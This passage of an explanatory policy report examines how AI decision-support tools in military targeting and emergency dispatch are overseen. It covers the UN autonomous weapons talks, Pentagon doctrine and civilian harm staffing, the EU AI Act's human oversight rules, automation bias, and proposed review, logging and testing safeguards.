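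The convention's members agreed on 21 November to develop an instrument within two years, but left its legal nature open because any member can block a decision. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The UN's disarmament chief called the agreement a "significant achievement", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Even a binding treaty in 2028 would not cover casualty estimates if it kept the September definition.

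### American policy and the civilian harm programme

Directive 3000.09 requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise appropriate judgement when they use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It also requires realistic testing and, for many autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before use. The directive covers functions that suggest targets to an operator if they are part of a weapon, but a separate planning program such as Maven probably falls outside it. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. President Trump ordered a revision in June 2026, but IANS reported that the Pentagon had not released it by late September.

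The joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces choose what to attack, is more relevant to decision support. The Pentagon revised it in April 2026 without announcing the change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says the new version anticipates systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The revision also adds material on reducing civilian harm and says clear ethical guidelines are needed, but does not supply them. According to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same report, the doctrine warns forces against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

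The Pentagon's civilian harm programme was supposed to provide people who could question these decisions. Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, approved its action plan in 2022. In the defence act for 2023, Congress required the Pentagon to operate a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which collects lessons and develops guidance. The act lists the centre's tasks but sets no minimum number of staff.

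The centre shrank from roughly 40 people in January 2025 to nine at the end of the year, according to the Pentagon's own report to Congress, cited in Shoker and Dorsey's *Testing the Limits*. The paper describes this as a cut of about two thirds, but those figures imply more than three quarters. The legal requirement and the annual report to Congress remained, but the centre lost most of the people who could do the work. Hegseth also ordered a second "ruthless review" of the military's lawyers during the war with Iran.

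According to the Pentagon, the reduced centre has developed a map layer for Maven that shows the civilian environment, and an AI assistant that cut the time needed to validate this information by 97% in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey point out that nobody has independently verified the claim, and that saving time does not necessarily improve accuracy.

### Europe's rule for emergency services

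The EU's AI Act, a binding law, requires companies that supply high-risk AI to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias (their tendency to over-rely on it), interpret its output, and disregard that output or stop the system. These requirements are in Article 14. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign this oversight to competent, trained people with the authority to act. A warning that a dispatcher must obey, or that only a distant manager can cancel, would be hard to reconcile with these duties.

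The Act lists AI that classifies emergency calls, sets priorities for dispatching ambulances, police or firefighters, or sorts emergency patients by urgency. The Copenhagen cardiac arrest software would probably qualify. A map like One Concern's might also qualify if a city used it to decide where to send crews first, although a general forecast of an earthquake's total deaths would fit the description less well. A triage scale consisting only of rules that people wrote would generally not count as AI under the Act, even if nurses followed it too readily.

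Article 14 concerns the oversight a system makes possible and does not guarantee that people exercise it. A hospital could give its staff clear warnings and an override button, and they might still accept half of the wrong recommendations, as the participants, mostly nurses, did in the small study. The article also does not name the opposite error of rejecting correct output, and a dispatcher who ignored hundreds of correct alerts would be exercising the freedom to disregard them.

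The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The same triage program could therefore be subject to Article 14 in a civilian hospital but not in a military field hospital. The duties for listed emergency systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, emergency services have to rely largely on other laws and their own procedures.

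### Changing how officers review an estimate

A headquarters could require officers to write down their own estimate before they see the machine's, without waiting for a treaty. This avoids anchoring and leaves a record of their initial judgement. If the officer estimates 12 casualties and the software estimates 3, the system could require a second person to explain the difference before anyone approves the strike.

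Writing down an answer before consulting an AI does not prevent deference. Forty-six physicians who first answered alone still gave up most of their right answers when a language model was wrong but supplied a source that seemed to support it. Second checks on large disagreements might catch some of these errors. First estimates for 1,000 targets would take about 83 hours at five minutes each.

The display could also show a range of outcomes. For a house in the invented Gaza sector, showing a 90% chance of zero people and a 10% chance of 20 would present a different choice from showing only the average, 2. The military would then need a different cut-off. A strike on this house would need higher approval if the cut-off were a 5% chance of killing more than ten civilians, but not if it were an average of ten.

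PAGER already publishes probabilities in this way, but it draws on decades of recorded death tolls. A military without outcome data would have to guess its range, and a narrow guess might be more misleading than a single number. Commanders could also pick the end of the range that suited them, though tying the approval rule to the probability would make that harder.

The Israeli experiment found that explanations can make a recommendation more acceptable, so some prompts should direct attention to evidence against it. Before approving a building as a target, an officer might have to state when the newest image was taken and what a search of public listings had found. Either answer might have revealed the school at Minab. These questions would be more useful than asking whether the officer had considered civilians, which people can answer with a click.

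The best experimental support for a prompt is indirect, because the physicians who did better with a traffic-light rating may have just deferred to it. A busy reviewer could also learn to type "none found" every time. A headquarters could test for this by hiding known civilian sites in the review list, much as airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. The headquarters would need a reliable way to remove the planted sites before the list became an order.

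Minimum review times are meant to prevent the 20-second approvals that +972's sources described. If the approval button stayed locked for ten minutes per target, one reviewer could approve at most 48 targets in an eight-hour shift, and 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours of review, or just over eight hours for twenty reviewers. A lock cannot ensure that reviewers use the time to check the target, and none of the studies described here tested one on targeting officers. The pathology experiment suggests that extra time might reduce the size of mistakes more than their number.

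The stronger evidence on workload and fatigue suggests limiting how many cases each person reviews. Human Rights Watch proposes keeping speed and scale within users' cognitive capacities. A headquarters would then have to employ more reviewers or attack fewer targets, which is probably why a locked button would be easier to introduce.

### Checking the record and testing the system

A useful log would store the estimate the officer saw, the images the officer opened, any judgement the officer had made earlier, and each change to the plan. If planners moved the impact point five times and the casualty forecast fell from 12 to 9, just below a cut-off of 10, a reviewer could later ask whether the strike had become safer or the planners had only found a point where the forecast was too low.

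The Vincennes investigation needed such records, because testimony alone would not have established that the airliner was climbing. The EU already requires high-risk civilian systems to keep automatic logs, which organisations using them must normally retain for at least six months. At the Pentagon, a lack of records about AI use has made even basic comparisons difficult. Detailed logs can, however, expose intelligence sources. Officers who fear prosecution may also write notes to protect themselves, so a record of what they opened and when is more trustworthy than their written explanations.

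A military has to compare a random sample of forecasts with the deaths that followed, including for strikes that nobody complained about, because it cannot tell from logs whether a forecast was right. After enough checks, planners could correct for the underestimates that get through when strikes are approved only if the forecast is below a cut-off.

The work would be slow for the civilian protection centre at its present size. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in the first 38 days, according to Shoker and Dorsey. If each check took four hours, nine people working 40-hour weeks would need more than 14 weeks to check one target in ten, even if they had no other duties. They would also undercount deaths when bodies lay under rubble or investigators could not reach the site. Counting the dead in attacked houses would not show which houses planners had wrongly spared, so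 aerial observation of some rejected targets would have to supplement the count.

Shoker and Dorsey want governments to prove before deployment that a system can operate within the law, instead of waiting for evidence of harm. They argue that AI companies mainly test models in controlled settings, often to compare them with competitors. Those tests provide little information about how a tired officer would use the system while a superior demands more targets. They think tests should cover the whole arrangement, including the model, its data and display, the operators, the command structure and the pace of decisions.

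Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model before outsiders had tested it, which is a good argument for independent testing. The Copenhagen trial also gives good reason to test people and software together.

Such tests need many cases when mistakes are rare. A system that makes no errors in 300 suitable test cases probably has an error rate below 1% (with 95% confidence). Showing a rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without an error. Human Rights Watch says that data from one conflict may be a poor guide to another, so a tool tested in a desert might need new tests in a crowded city. Software updates could also make earlier results obsolete. Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states meet conditions including predictability, explainability and human control.

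### Can lawful strikes be too many?

These safeguards are all meant to improve individual decisions. They would not resolve Shereshevsky and Shany's worry that producing targets faster erodes restraint even when every strike is lawful. Shereshevsky finds this most troubling where hostility between the parties has already weakened their moral and practical reasons for holding back.

One proposal would tighten the proportionality rule for AI-assisted attacks. A strike would be presumed unlawful if its expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold. Alternatively, the law could allow strikes above the threshold only against high-value targets. Under the first version, if the threshold were five civilians, for example, an attack expected to kill eight would be presumed unlawful even if a commander thought the target justified the deaths. This is stricter than the American cut-off, which refers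 the strike to a more senior person but does not change the legal test.

Shereshevsky acknowledges two difficulties with the rule. Somebody has to decide what counts as a high-value target, and a military that wanted to keep attacking could define the term too broadly. The rule could also encourage defenders to hide more fighters and weapons among civilians, since they could work out from a fixed limit roughly how many civilians they needed nearby for protection.

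A limit on each strike also does not limit the total number of deaths. Fifty attacks a day that each kill four people would stay below a threshold of five and kill 200 people a day. A ceiling on deaths across a whole campaign would address this more directly, but commanders might reach it early and be unable to attack an important target later.

Fixed thresholds also reward low estimates. If the strict rule applied only to AI-assisted strikes, a planner could avoid it by replacing a tested forecast with a colleague's rough guess. An investigator might not be able to tell, because intelligence reports do not always say which findings came from software. Applying the threshold to all strikes would close that loophole, but it would also affect wars where software has not sped up the attacks.

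### When added checks cost lives

Delaying a strike for review can also cause deaths. Suppose a launcher will fire at a town in ten minutes, probably killing five residents. A 15-minute review would reduce the expected civilian deaths from striking the launcher from two to one, but the launcher would fire before the review ended. If the target were an ammunition depot that would still be there tomorrow, the same review would save one person and the delay would do little harm.

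A single minimum review time for every decision would therefore be a mistake. Singapore's objection about air defence is strongest for systems that intercept incoming missiles. The Patriot crew in 2003 could not have waited ten minutes if the target had really been a missile. The objection is much weaker for a target chosen long in advance, as Minab apparently was. For crews like the Patriot's, militaries can do most of the checking beforehand by testing the identification rules against friendly aircraft and making sure the crew has a working radio.

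Making dispatchers write down a diagnosis before they see a cardiac arrest alert could also delay chest compressions. The service could instead silently record what the software detected and later compare it with what the dispatcher did, which would measure disagreement without slowing the call.

Better tools might also prevent deaths that cautious people would cause without them. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict says AI could help militaries improve their record on civilian casualties if humans remain accountable. Russia went further in Geneva, claiming that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm. Shoker and Dorsey answer that the public evidence that AI reduces casualties is poor and contested, but they accept that technology can raise the legal standard. If software makes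 it feasible to check every target for a nearby school, a commander may have less excuse for skipping the check.

Human Rights Watch's moratorium might permit a tool that only gives people reasons to call off an attack, since it would not be the basis for choosing a target. A military could also make it easier to act on an alert to stop a strike than on a recommendation to start one. If too many alerts were false, however, officers would call off strikes on real military targets and learn to ignore the warnings. The Army exercise behind the 97% figure would have been a good place to measure this, by planting schools and clinics among the targets and comparing how many the staff found with and without the assistant.
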